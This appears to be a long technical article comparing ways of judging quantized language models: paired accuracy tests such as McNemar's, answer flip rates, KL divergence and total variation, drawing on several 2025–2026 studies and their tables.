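Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, similarly objects that KL divergence, as an average over tokens, doesn't separate harmless changes from harmful ones. A compressed model may paraphrase an answer without making it worse, but a single different token may also be a logical error or cut the answer short. Migdał therefore prefers to run the tasks.

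Most chat systems sample their answers, so the baseline's answers also vary from run to run, as Dutta and colleagues showed by running one model repeatedly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 flipped about 20% of the answers, and compressing the weights to 4 bits, with no sampling, flipped 20.6%. An owner who accepts the flips from sampling would need to justify rejecting a similar number from compression.

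Sampling doesn't change the model's probabilities, so a user who asks the baseline the same question many times will still get the same answer most often. Compression can change which answer is most common, and asking again won't restore the old one. But a user who asks only once will find this difference hard to notice.

### McNemar's test

Judging by accuracy still requires a way to tell a real loss from luck. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for comparing two percentages measured on the same people. Here the "people" are benchmark questions. Let b be the number of answers that go from right to wrong after compression, and c the number that go from wrong to right. If the two models are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. Questions that both models get right, or both get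 wrong, don't help to decide which model is better. McNemar's statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 30 change from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. The statistic is (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0. Without a correction for small samples, the p-value is about 0.025, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in forty.

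Kübler and colleagues compute the coin-toss probability directly instead of using the approximation. They test only for losses in accuracy, because a gain is no reason to reject a compressed model. The chance of 50 or more heads in 80 tosses is 0.0165.

The same counts give the margin of error. Each question adds −1 to the difference in score if the answer was lost, +1 if it was gained and 0 otherwise. When the true difference is zero, the variance of that number is simply the flip rate, so for N questions

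standard error of the accuracy difference = √(flip rate / N) = √(b + c) / N

Flips matter even to people who care only about accuracy, because more flips make the measured change in accuracy less certain. With 80 balanced flips in 1,000 questions, the standard error of that change is about 0.9 percentage points. With 20 flips it would be 0.45, and with 200 it would be 1.4.

Many evaluators wrongly treat the two scores as independent. Benchmark software prints a separate error for each model, and combining the two errors in the example gives 2.1 points instead of 0.9. The 2-point loss would then look like noise. Kübler and colleagues estimate that this mistake more than doubles the apparent noise for typical compressed models.

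A test like this, run at the usual 5% level, has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 2.5 standard errors, which is 2.2 points in the example with 80 flips. It would often miss a smaller loss. The 2.5 figure comes from the relation behind Singh's formula for the number of questions, solved here for the margin.

### Same flips, different losses

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Small 3.1, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They left out the MATH benchmark for the 70B model because the software failed to read its answers properly.

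They also ran the 8B baseline four more times under conditions that in theory change nothing: a plain repeat, different serving software, one GPU instead of eight, and an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, even though the model always took its top token. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In the plain repeat, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model has to write out a whole solution.

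FP8 in the table means 8-bit floating-point weights and activations. The "8-bit cache" versions keep the 16-bit weights but store and process the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits. The p-values come from pooling all the questions.

| Model and change | Flip rate | Change in accuracy (points) | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain repeat | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 8B, older GPUs | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
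| 8B, FP8 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.19 | below 0.0001 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.14 | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit integers | 4.2% | −0.61 | 0.14 | below 0.0001 |
| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 10.6% | −0.87 | 0.21 | below 0.0001 |

The FP8 and 8-bit-cache versions of the 8B model are the best evidence for judging by task results. They flipped almost the same number of answers, 2,201 and 2,283, but 1,095 of the FP8 flips were losses, almost exactly half, compared with 1,241 for the 8-bit cache. The 70B model with 8-bit integers flipped less than half as many answers as the 8B model in FP8, yet it clearly lost accuracy. A rule that rejected any model with more than 5% flips would exclude the harmless FP8 version and accept the damaged 70B model.

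Kübler and colleagues also argue against using a fixed threshold to dismiss small accuracy changes. A loss of 1.73 points on 25,000 questions is far outside the noise, so accuracy did reveal the damage here, given enough questions and a paired test. Dutta and colleagues had described changes of 0–2% as negligible and concluded that accuracy misses the damage.

They go too far in saying that there is no principled way to set up a statistical test for flips. They could use their own repeats to test whether a compressed model differs from the baseline more than the baseline differs from itself. The FP8 version plainly does, at 8.7% against 1.3–2.8%. That would show that compression changed the model's answers, but not that the model got worse.

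The headline claim, that the method can confidently detect a loss of 0.3%, also needs some caution. It rests on the 70B model with an 8-bit cache. Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways: they pool all the questions, they check whether the most significant drop on any one benchmark is larger than chance would produce, and they merge the benchmarks' p-values using Fisher's method. For this model the three resulting p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They count a model as degraded if any of the three is below 0.05, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, and they tested 13 compressed models, so one or two borderline alarms are about what chance would produce.

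The same rule flags an 8B version with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, one of the mildest forms of compression in the study. Its pooled accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. The flag is mostly due to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on which 17 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right.

Pooling can also hide a loss. The four 8B versions with 8-bit weights show almost no change overall, but on MATH they all scored below all five baseline runs (44.3% to 44.7%, compared with 44.9% to 45.3%). None of these losses is conclusive alone. In the FP8 version, 424 solutions changed from right to wrong and 377 from wrong to right, a borderline significant difference. But someone who wanted the model for mathematics should probably pay more attention to the lower scores across all four versions than to the pooled result.

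### Compressed models that beat their baseline

If a compressed model can be better than its original, a distance measure will penalise the improvement. Kübler and colleagues give a clear example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B in which two of every four weights are zero. After pruning, its makers trained it further to imitate the outputs of a stronger model or the original. Its overall score fell by 2.6 points, but its score on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, rose from 38.5% to 46.6%. On that test, 124 answers changed from wrong to right and 63 from right to wrong. McNemar's statistic is 19.9, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

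The model's score rose by 8 points on MuSR and fell by 6 on MATH, yet its flip rate was higher on MuSR (24.7%) than on MATH (19.0%). Anyone reading only the flip rates would conclude that compression had done more harm on MuSR.

The extra training may well explain the gain, so this isn't evidence that rounding weights improves a model. The best source on plain quantization is *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. It covers FP8, 8-bit integers and 4-bit weights. Some compressed models beat their baselines by margins that look impressive. The 8B model with 8-bit integers scored 84.8% on GSM8K, compared with 82.8% for the original.

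But their first group of benchmarks gives 63 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline (seven tests, three formats and three sizes). The compressed model scored higher in 13, the same in 6 and lower in 44. If compression had no effect, the numbers of higher and lower scores should be roughly equal. The comparisons aren't independent, since three compressed models share each baseline, but the pattern looks like a small real loss, averaging about 0.3 points, plus noise. Most of the 13 higher scores are probably noise, so a 2-point rise in a model's GSM8K score after compression is a poor reason to expect it to be better at mathematics.

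The argument from improvement is therefore a strong objection to using distance from the baseline to judge models that have had further training, but a fairly weak one for models that have only been quantised.

### How much could these tests have missed?

Kurtić and colleagues call FP8 "effectively lossless" and find 4-bit weights better than they expected. On the first group of benchmarks, the 8-bit models kept 99.75% of the baseline score on average and the 4-bit models 99.36%. They used this group to choose their quantization settings, so the scores may be slightly high. On a second, harder group, which they held back for checking, every model kept at least 96%.

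Kurtić's group doesn't report flips, so the margin of error for its results has to be estimated from another study. Kübler and colleagues ran the same six harder benchmarks on a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B that Kurtić's group had made. Given the flip counts from that run, a plain average of the six accuracies has an 80% chance of revealing a loss of about 1 point. Half of the noise in that average comes from IFEval, a test of following instructions, which has only 541 questions but counts as much as MMLU-Pro with its 12,032. Pooling the questions, so that each counts equally, would lower the detectable loss to about 0.6 points.

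By pooling questions, Kübler and colleagues found beyond reasonable doubt that this 4-bit model had lost 1.73 points. Their result is consistent with the paper by Kurtić and colleagues, who think the loss is small enough to accept for a model that costs two to three times less per query.

Their tests of open-ended writing are less sensitive. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges replies to 500 prompts, the confidence intervals of all versions overlapped. If compression changed one verdict in five, a single run of 500 prompts would reliably detect only losses of about 5 points or more. The 4-bit 8B model scored 24.0% and its baseline 25.8%, a difference too small for this test to distinguish from chance.

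They also compared the wording of replies. The 4-bit 8B model shared many fewer words with its baseline than the larger models did with theirs. Its replies scored 0.58 out of 1 for word overlap, but 0.94 for similarity in meaning. This fits Migdał's point about paraphrase. However, a reply with one wrong number would also score high for similarity in meaning, so the result can't show that the replies were equally good.

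Migdał's own tests, published in August 2026 on the blog of the software company Quesma, used a much newer model, Qwen3.8 27B. The 16-bit version takes up 55 GB, while a 4-bit version takes up 17 GB and fits on a gaming graphics card. Migdał ran GPQA Diamond, the instruction-following test IFBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which the model carries out 89 tasks on a computer's command line. The 4-bit version matched the original on all three. A 10.7 GB 2-bit version did about as well as the original on IFBench, slightly worse on GPQA and noticeably worse on Terminal-Bench, where it still scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.7. At 1 bit, the model did no better than guessing on GPQA.

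A buyer can use these results, and no distance measure would have supplied them. They also show that the setting for how long the model reasons affects GPQA scores far more than compression to 4 bits does. But the tests are small, so the table gives the loss that each comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting. For Migdał's tests, the flip rates are assumed to be 10–20%, with one run per question.

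| Comparison that found no clear loss | Questions | Flip rate | Detectable loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kübler and colleagues, 8B in FP8 | 25,282 | 8.7% | 0.5 |
| Kübler and colleagues, Mistral in FP8 | 25,282 | 6.8% | 0.4 |
| Kübler and colleagues, 70B in FP8 | 20,282 | 3.2% | 0.3 |
| Migdał, IFBench | about 300 | 10–20% | 5–6 |
| Migdał, GPQA Diamond | 198 | 10–20% | 6–8 |
| Migdał, Terminal-Bench | 89 | 10–20% | 8–12 |

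The 4-bit Qwen could be 5 points worse at command-line work, and Terminal-Bench would probably not detect the difference. Larger tests are expensive. Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented GPUs and still did not run the 8-bit version on Terminal-Bench.

Running a small test many times helps only partly. Kurtić and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from models trained for step-by-step reasoning, and single runs on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, varied by 4 to 9 points. Averaging the runs reduces that randomness, but the test still has only 30 problems. Kübler and colleagues warn against counting repeated runs as new questions, because adding runs could then make the p-value arbitrarily small. They first average each model's runs on each question, then randomly swap the two models' averages on each question to see how often chance alone gives as large a difference.

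Companies with a lot of traffic can measure outcomes on real work. OpenRouter handles billions of requests a month and passes them on to many companies that host the same models. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) announced that OpenRouter would send requests involving tool calls, where the model operates other software, to a group of hosts with measurably better success rates. Clark reports that results differ between hosts in practice, although the same weights at the same precision should in theory give the same results. A paired test isn't possible because different hosts answer different requests. With success rates around 90%, though, about 11,000 requests per host would be enough to detect a gap of 1 percentage point, provided the requests were equally difficult.

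Few people who deploy a compressed model have that much data, and this is the strongest part of the other side's reply. A benchmark covers a handful of uses, and a model may do well on all of them and badly on the one its owner needs. Suppose a law firm has 500 questions of its own with known answers. At a flip rate of 9%, it could reliably detect only a loss of at least 3.3 points. Most of its documents have no answer key, but the firm can still run both models on them and check whether compression changed the probabilities.

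Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists how differences in prompts, scoring methods and hosts make scores from different sources hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. A firm also can't run McNemar's test on published averages, because the test requires both models' answers to the same questions under the same conditions.

A task score can also miss costs that users notice. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compares hosts of GLM 5.2, which its developer released in 8 bits and other companies compressed to 4. The 4-bit versions used 6% more tokens per problem and sometimes kept generating until they hit the token limit, so users paid 40% more at one host whose listed price matched the developer's. Their output probabilities also differed detectably from the original's. Migdał found that the 2-bit Qwen also wrote about a quarter more tokens than the original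 on tasks that both solved. An evaluator who cares about results could measure cost as well, but would first have to suspect that it had changed.

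## KL divergence or total variation: what each says about changed choices

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a compressed model has moved from its baseline, but some people prefer total variation, the share of probability that has moved. In Felicio's measurements, total variation gave a narrower estimate of how many of the model's decisions had changed. A KL divergence of 0.04 nats corresponded to between 2.6% and 11.3% of tokens flipped, depending on the model and the text, while a total variation of 0.04 usually corresponded to between 3.6% and 5.2%.

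### The case for KL divergence

KL divergence picks up changes that perplexity misses. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) used two methods to train a 49-billion-weight NVIDIA model to work in a 4-bit format. Quantization-aware training continues ordinary next-token training with the weights in 4 bits. Quantization-aware distillation trains the 4-bit model to match the 16-bit model's probabilities by minimising KL divergence.

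| | KL divergence from 16-bit model | Cross-entropy on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 0 | 0.408 |
| Quantization-aware training | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| Quantization-aware distillation | 0.004 | 0.416 |

The first 4-bit model looks identical to the original by cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and the second looks slightly worse, yet the first has moved nearly 80 times as far from the original. The two also differed on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The 16-bit model scored 46.0%, the distilled 4-bit model 45.6% and the other 4-bit model 41.5%. Both kinds of training worked equally well on a different model that had gone through only one stage of fine-tuning.

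This is good evidence for measuring distance from the baseline as well as perplexity. *REAL-Q* (2026), which presents a quantization method, uses KL divergence as its main measure for the same reason. The evidence for choosing KL divergence over total variation is weaker, because total variation would probably have exposed the first model too.

KL divergence does have an advantage as a quantity to minimise. *SoftWater* (2026) writes out what happens when compression adds an error δ_v to the logit z_v of each token:

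KL = ln Σ_v exp(z_v + δ_v) − ln Σ_v exp(z_v) − Σ_v p(v) δ_v

The slope of this expression with respect to δ_v is q(v) − p(v), the compressed model's probability minus the baseline's. Training therefore raises a token's logit when its probability is too low and lowers it when it is too high. The function has a smooth minimum at zero and is roughly quadratic nearby, so software can look for good low-bit weights by solving a quadratic problem. Total variation has a kink wherever the two models give a token the same probability, although Felicio cites researchers who have trained models on it.

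Minimising KL divergence doesn't always help much. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding this objective to OmniQuant, a method that adjusts a quantized model on sample text. The gains were modest, varied between bit widths and datasets, and depended on the choice of sample text.

KL divergence also adds up over a text. The divergence between the two models' distributions over 500-token texts equals the sum of the divergences at the 500 positions, averaged over texts the baseline writes. Total variation has no such rule. Both measures can be computed from the same teacher-forced run of the two models, so compute isn't a reason to prefer either one.

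### Total variation as a rate of agreement

Total variation always lies between 0 and 1, so readers can treat it as a percentage. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* turns it into a rate of agreement, the expected acceptance rate:

EAR = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v min( P_t(v), Q_t(v) )

The inner sum is the overlap between the two distributions, which equals one minus their total variation. In the earlier close-contest example, the baseline gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the compressed model gives them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10. The overlap is 0.42 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.92.

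To see why this is a rate of agreement, suppose both models sample their tokens but may share a source of randomness. They can't both choose A more than 42% of the time, because the compressed model chooses it only that often. Likewise, they can't both choose B more than 40% of the time or C more than 10%, so they agree at most 92% of the time. They reach 92% if both receive the same token, picked from the overlap, in 92% of draws, and the baseline outputs A while the compressed model outputs B in the other 8%. Each model still produces every token at its own rate. Mathematicians call such a joint draw a coupling.

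Ordinary users don't share randomness between two models. If the models in this example sample independently, they agree 41% of the time, compared with 42% for two independent samples from the baseline. An EAR of 0.99 therefore means that compression need not change more than one sampled token in a hundred, not that a user will see 99% of the same words.

EAR also differs from the rate of agreement under greedy decoding. In the close contest the overlap is 92%, but the top token changes from A to B. The same paper compared a compressed Qwen3-8B, which had an EAR of 0.99, with its baseline on 15 prompts. Their top choices differed at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. EAR was measured on different text, so the two figures needn't match. The paper describes all the changes as minor, such as synonyms and punctuation.

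Pinsker's inequality links the two measures. With KL divergence in nats,

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

A low KL divergence therefore guarantees a low total variation, but the reverse isn't true. In the earlier example where a token's probability fell from 0.04 to one in a million, total variation was only about 0.04 but KL divergence was 0.38.

The paper on statistically lossless quantization calls Pinsker's limit loose, and its figures for Llama-3.1-8B mostly bear this out:

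| Bits per weight | KL divergence | Pinsker's limit on total variation | One minus EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0277 | 0.118 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.0068 | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

Each extra bit halves the rounding error and divides the KL divergence by about four. Total variation should halve with each extra bit, but it barely changes between 6 and 8 bits, and at 8 bits it is above the theoretical limit. This could be because the published figures are rounded, or because the paper counts only the ten most probable tokens.

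EAR differences of a few thousandths are therefore somewhat suspect. The paper also lists two mixed-precision versions of the same model. One uses 5.59 bits per weight and has an EAR of 0.994 and a KL divergence of 0.0039. The other uses 6.19 bits and has an EAR of 0.989 and a KL divergence of 0.0018. The first is closer to the baseline by EAR, but the second is closer by KL divergence, which is probably the better guide here.

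KL divergence's sensitivity to small changes depends on careful arithmetic. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard software function for computing the divergence is least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original.

### From token probabilities to answers

Several tokens can stand for the same answer. Suppose the baseline gives "Yes", "yes" and "No" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the compressed model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Total variation between the two token distributions is 0.2. But if a grader ignores capitalisation, both models answer yes with probability 0.8, and total variation between the answer distributions is zero.

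Qamar and colleagues prove that merging tokens into answers in this way can never raise total variation. The change in an answer's probability is the sum of the changes in its tokens' probabilities. Increases and decreases can cancel, so the size of that sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. If total variation over the vocabulary is 0.05, total variation over the answers is therefore at most 0.05.

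They prove the same for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint M:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1, and it is only about 0.02 in the example of the token that fell to one in a million. The proof first establishes the result for KL divergence, so the theorem is no reason to prefer total variation to KL divergence. The theorem also doesn't determine how many answers flip, because a tiny movement is enough to flip the choice between two nearly tied answers.

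The experiment had 120 runs, covering five models, four benchmarks and six precisions from 16 bits down to 2. Twenty were 16-bit baselines, which leaves 100 comparisons. In the main example, the 4-bit Teuken-7B on PIQA described earlier, total variation was 0.560, so more than half of the probability had moved. A 4-bit K-quant version, which mixes precisions, had a total variation of 0.136.

That is a striking difference between two versions with nearly equal accuracy. But the full results show that total variation, as measured in this experiment, says little about how many answers change:

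| Model and format | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Answer flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B, mixed 4-bit | PIQA | +0.3 | 3.43% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B, uniform 4-bit | PIQA | −0.2 | 4.84% | 0.560 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed 2-bit | PIQA | −3.4 | 6.91% | 0.055 |
| Mistral-7B, uniform 4-bit | CausalBench | −4.8 | 78.47% | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed 2-bit | CausalBench | 0.0 | 0.00% | 0.262 |

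The 2-bit Mistral flipped more PIQA answers than the uniform 4-bit Teuken, although its total variation was a tenth as large. On CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning, the 4-bit Mistral flipped nearly four answers in five with a total variation of 0.030. Llama-3.1-8B flipped none because it gave the same answer to every question at every precision.

The two columns measure different things because Qamar and colleagues computed total variation for the first token after the prompt, but chose each answer by the probability of its full wording. A model might spread its first-token probability over many possible openings without changing which option it prefers. The uniform 4-bit Teuken had a total variation between 0.51 and 0.56 on all four benchmarks, while its answer flip rate ranged from 4.6% to 35.1%. First-token total variation seems to depend more on the model and the prompt format than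 on the questions.

Qamar and colleagues say that their measures show fidelity to the baseline but don't establish correctness. An experiment can test whether total variation predicts changed choices only if it measures both at the same positions.

### Why token flips follow the square root of KL divergence

Felicio did this for 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of alteration were simple rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, three pruning methods, quantization of the model's record of earlier tokens, layer removal and random noise in the weights. The texts included mathematics problems, MMLU questions and Wikipedia articles. Each of the 54 combinations of a model and a text collection had its own baseline run, and Felicio used teacher forcing to compare every altered copy with the matching baseline run.

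Within one combination, the token flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, because flips grow in proportion to the errors in the logits and KL divergence grows with the square of those errors.

Take flips first. Call the gap between the top two logits the lead. Suppose 2% of positions have a lead below 0.1, which is 0.2 of all positions per unit of lead, and compression changes every lead by 0.1. Half of the changes widen the lead and flip nothing. The other half flip every position whose lead was below 0.1, so 1% of tokens flip. If the errors double to 0.2, twice as many positions are within reach of a flip, and 2% of tokens flip. In general,

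token flip rate ≈ ½ × (share of positions per unit of lead, near zero) × (average change in lead)

The half rests on the finding, mentioned earlier, that compression narrows the lead about as often as it widens it.

KL divergence behaves differently. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so the first-order effects of δ cancel in the formula from *SoftWater*. This leaves half the variance of the logit errors, weighted by the baseline's probabilities. For example, if two tokens have baseline probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and compression narrows the gap between their logits by 0.1, total variation is 0.024 and KL divergence is 0.0012. Narrowing the gap by 0.2 instead about doubles total variation, to 0.049, and quadruples KL divergence, to 0.0049.

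The flip rate scaled with KL divergence raised to a power between about 0.46 and 0.58; an exact square root would be 0.5. The power differed reliably from 0.5 in 30 of the 52 combinations with enough data, so the square-root rule is an approximation. Still, the nine kinds of alteration followed nearly the same curve. When Felicio fitted the curve without one kind and used it to predict that kind's flips, the average error was at most 5.5%. Only layer removal clearly departed from the curve, with about 5% fewer flips than its KL divergence would suggest.

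The rule holds up to about 0.25 nats, which covers most 4-bit models. Above that, the square root increasingly underestimates flips. The rule no longer works at 2 bits, where between 94% and 100% of tokens flip.

Improvements therefore look larger in KL divergence than in changed tokens. Halving the divergence removes only about 29% of the flips. Felicio tested versions of Google's Gemma 3 trained for 4-bit use. Their KL divergence was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of ordinary 4-bit versions, but their token flip rate was 0.55 to 0.77 times as high.

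### Why the same KL divergence can mean different numbers of flips

Felicio calls the token flip rate divided by the square root of KL divergence the conversion factor. If it were the same everywhere, anyone could turn a published KL divergence into a flip rate. But across the 54 combinations it ran from 0.130 to 0.565. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so a KL divergence of 0.04 means

- 0.130 × 0.2 = 2.6% of tokens flipped at one end of the range, and
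- 0.565 × 0.2 = 11.3% at the other.

The factor depends heavily on the text. For each of the nine models that Felicio tested on all four collections of model-written text, it varied 1.6- to 2.6-fold between collections. It was always lowest on GSM8K mathematics problems and highest on continuations of Wikipedia articles.

Most of this comes from the order of two operations. A published KL divergence is an average over tokens, and a reader who wants flips takes the square root of that average. But flips depend on the size of the change at each token, so the root should come before the average. The two orders give the same result only when every token has the same divergence:

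| | KL divergence at each token | Average | Root of the average | Average of the roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.04 everywhere | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Concentrated | 0.4 at one token in ten, 0 elsewhere | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.063 |

A report would give a divergence of 0.04 for both texts, although the second should have about a third as many flips. Mathematics solutions resemble the second text. Most of their tokens are nearly certain, such as the next digit of a number the model has already worked out, and a few uncertain tokens account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is spread across more tokens.

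Felicio splits the conversion factor into three parts:

flips / √KL = (flips / TV) × (TV / average root) × (average root / √KL)

Here TV is total variation, "average root" is the last column of the table and √KL is the column before it. The third part is 1 when the divergence is the same at every token, and falls as it becomes more concentrated. These are typical values, with the overall median of 0.47 for the second part:

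| | GSM8K | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Flips per unit of total variation | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Total variation per unit of average root | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average root divided by √KL | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Conversion factor (product) | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Flips at a KL divergence of 0.04 | 3.6% | 8.7% |

The third part accounts for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor. It also helps explain why Pinsker's limit is loose in practice, since the limit sets the third part to 1 and allows the second to be as high as 0.71.

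Switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence would not solve this problem. Although it is bounded, for small changes it is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so it also grows with the square of the error. Felicio found that its conversion factor varied 3.6-fold between combinations, almost as much as the 4.0-fold variation for KL divergence. Authors could avoid the problem by publishing the average of the per-token square roots, but they rarely do.

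### Why total variation is close to the token flip rate

Total variation grows in proportion to the error at every token, so averaging doesn't distort it. Across the 802 copies, the ratio of token flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of them. The typical ratio varied by a factor of only 1.33 across combinations of model and text.

This ratio is close to 1 because small movements of probability at many unflipped positions balance the flips at a few near-ties. The two measures match only on average, and at a single position they can be far apart. In the close contest, 8% of the probability moved and the token flipped, whereas 10% moved in the case with a clear favourite and the token stayed the same.

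The balance is exact in a simple case. Suppose only two tokens compete, and the first has probability p. If compression changes the lead by a small amount, total variation at that position is about p(1 − p) times the change. Now suppose also that all leads are equally common. To average over them, one has to add up p(1 − p) from a lead of zero upwards. But p(1 − p) is also the rate at which p rises as the lead grows, and p rises from 0.5 at a tie to 1 when the first token is certain. The sum is therefore ½, and

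total variation ≈ ½ × (share of positions per unit of lead) × (average change in lead)

This is the same as the formula for token flips, so the ratio is 1.

Real text departs from the simple case in two ways. Small leads are more common than large ones, which on its own raises the ratio, sometimes to more than four. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds to total variation but seldom causes a flip. This effect alone lowers the ratio, sometimes to a third. Both effects are strongest where the model is unsure, so they largely cancel, and together they gave ratios between 0.84 and 1.51.

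Felicio then simulated compression by adding random noise to the baseline's logits, choosing the amount of noise to match each copy's measured KL divergence. The simulation predicted each combination's ratio with a median error of 3.2%, without using any measurements of flips or total variation. So the ratio depends mainly on how the baseline spreads its probabilities, and it should stay near 1 for any compression method that disturbs the logits roughly as random noise would. Felicio warns against assuming this for fine-tuned models, which may change more systematically.

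### Reading numbers from two reports

Someone choosing a compressed model often has to compare published figures, possibly for different models and texts. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure gave the smaller value to the copy with more flips:

| Pairs compared | KL divergence wrong | Total variation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
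| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

When the model and text are the same, KL divergence and total variation predict flip rates almost equally well. With a constant fitted separately for each combination of model and text, KL divergence predicted a new copy's flip rate with a median error of 2.4%, compared with 1.6% for total variation. Even then, KL divergence can be converted into a flip rate only if some flip rates are already known.

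Across reports, KL divergence still gets about nine pairs in ten right. But many of those pairs are easy, because the copies range from ones rounded to 8 bits, which changes very little, to heavily pruned ones. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between two similar 4-bit models, where KL divergence would probably be wrong more often.

### What total variation guarantees

A ratio near 1 has been observed, but Felicio can prove only a weaker result. If the top token changes at some position, total variation there must be at least half the baseline's top margin, the gap in probability between its two most likely tokens.

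Moving one point of probability from the leader to its rival closes the gap by two points, so a flip requires moving at least half the top margin. In the close contest the margin was 0.10, so a flip needed at least 0.05 to move, and 0.08 moved. The clear favourite had a margin of 0.84, so a flip needed at least 0.42, and the 0.10 that moved could not have caused one.

Together with Pinsker's inequality, this implies that a flip at a position with top margin m requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 at that position.

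To turn the first guarantee into a limit on the flip rate, pick any threshold h. Positions with a top margin below h might all flip. The others can flip only where total variation is at least h/2, which limits how many there can be:

token flip rate ≤ (share of positions with a top margin below h) + 2 × TV / h

The limit is safe but very loose. Suppose 5% of positions have a top margin below 0.2 and total variation is 0.02. The limit is then 5% + 20% = 25%, but the expected flip rate is about 2%. The limit is this loose because it has to cover a compression method that moves probability only where doing so flips a token, which real methods don't do. In Felicio's data, the measured flip rate was typically 16% of the limit. The guarantee for single positions held at all 2.76 million flips checked.

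### Tests on new text and new models

Most of Felicio's analysis took shape as the results came in, which makes it easier to find patterns that don't last. Felicio therefore ran two tests with predictions fixed in advance. The first used eight of the original models on a new kind of text, short Python programs:

| Prediction | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as a power of KL divergence between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
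| Flips per unit of total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Every kind of compression stays within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |
| Total variation per unit of average root lies between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| The spread of divergence between tokens predicts the conversion factor to within 15% | 3 of 8 |

The range allowed for total variation was wide, but the actual values fell between 0.98 and 1.05. The 5.5% prediction was too strict, since only 38% of the original combinations would have passed it. Even so, one method on one model missed the KL curve by 43%. Felicio again traced much of the problem to averaging. Pruning half of the weights spread the divergence over more tokens than other methods did, so KL divergence understated the flips that pruning caused. The typical deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7% when measured against total variation, though Felicio made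 this comparison only after seeing the results.

The second test used three new models on four kinds of text, and included compressed versions running on the software that people actually use. Of 38 such versions, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. But Felicio had predicted that all of them would, and several other predictions also failed. On code, the typical ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, against a predicted minimum of 0.99. Felicio also tried to predict the flips on one text from those on another, and had said that total variation would be off by at most 10%:

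| Model | Typical error with total variation | Typical error with KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.5% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 15.6% | 51.8% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 9.8% | 34.1% |

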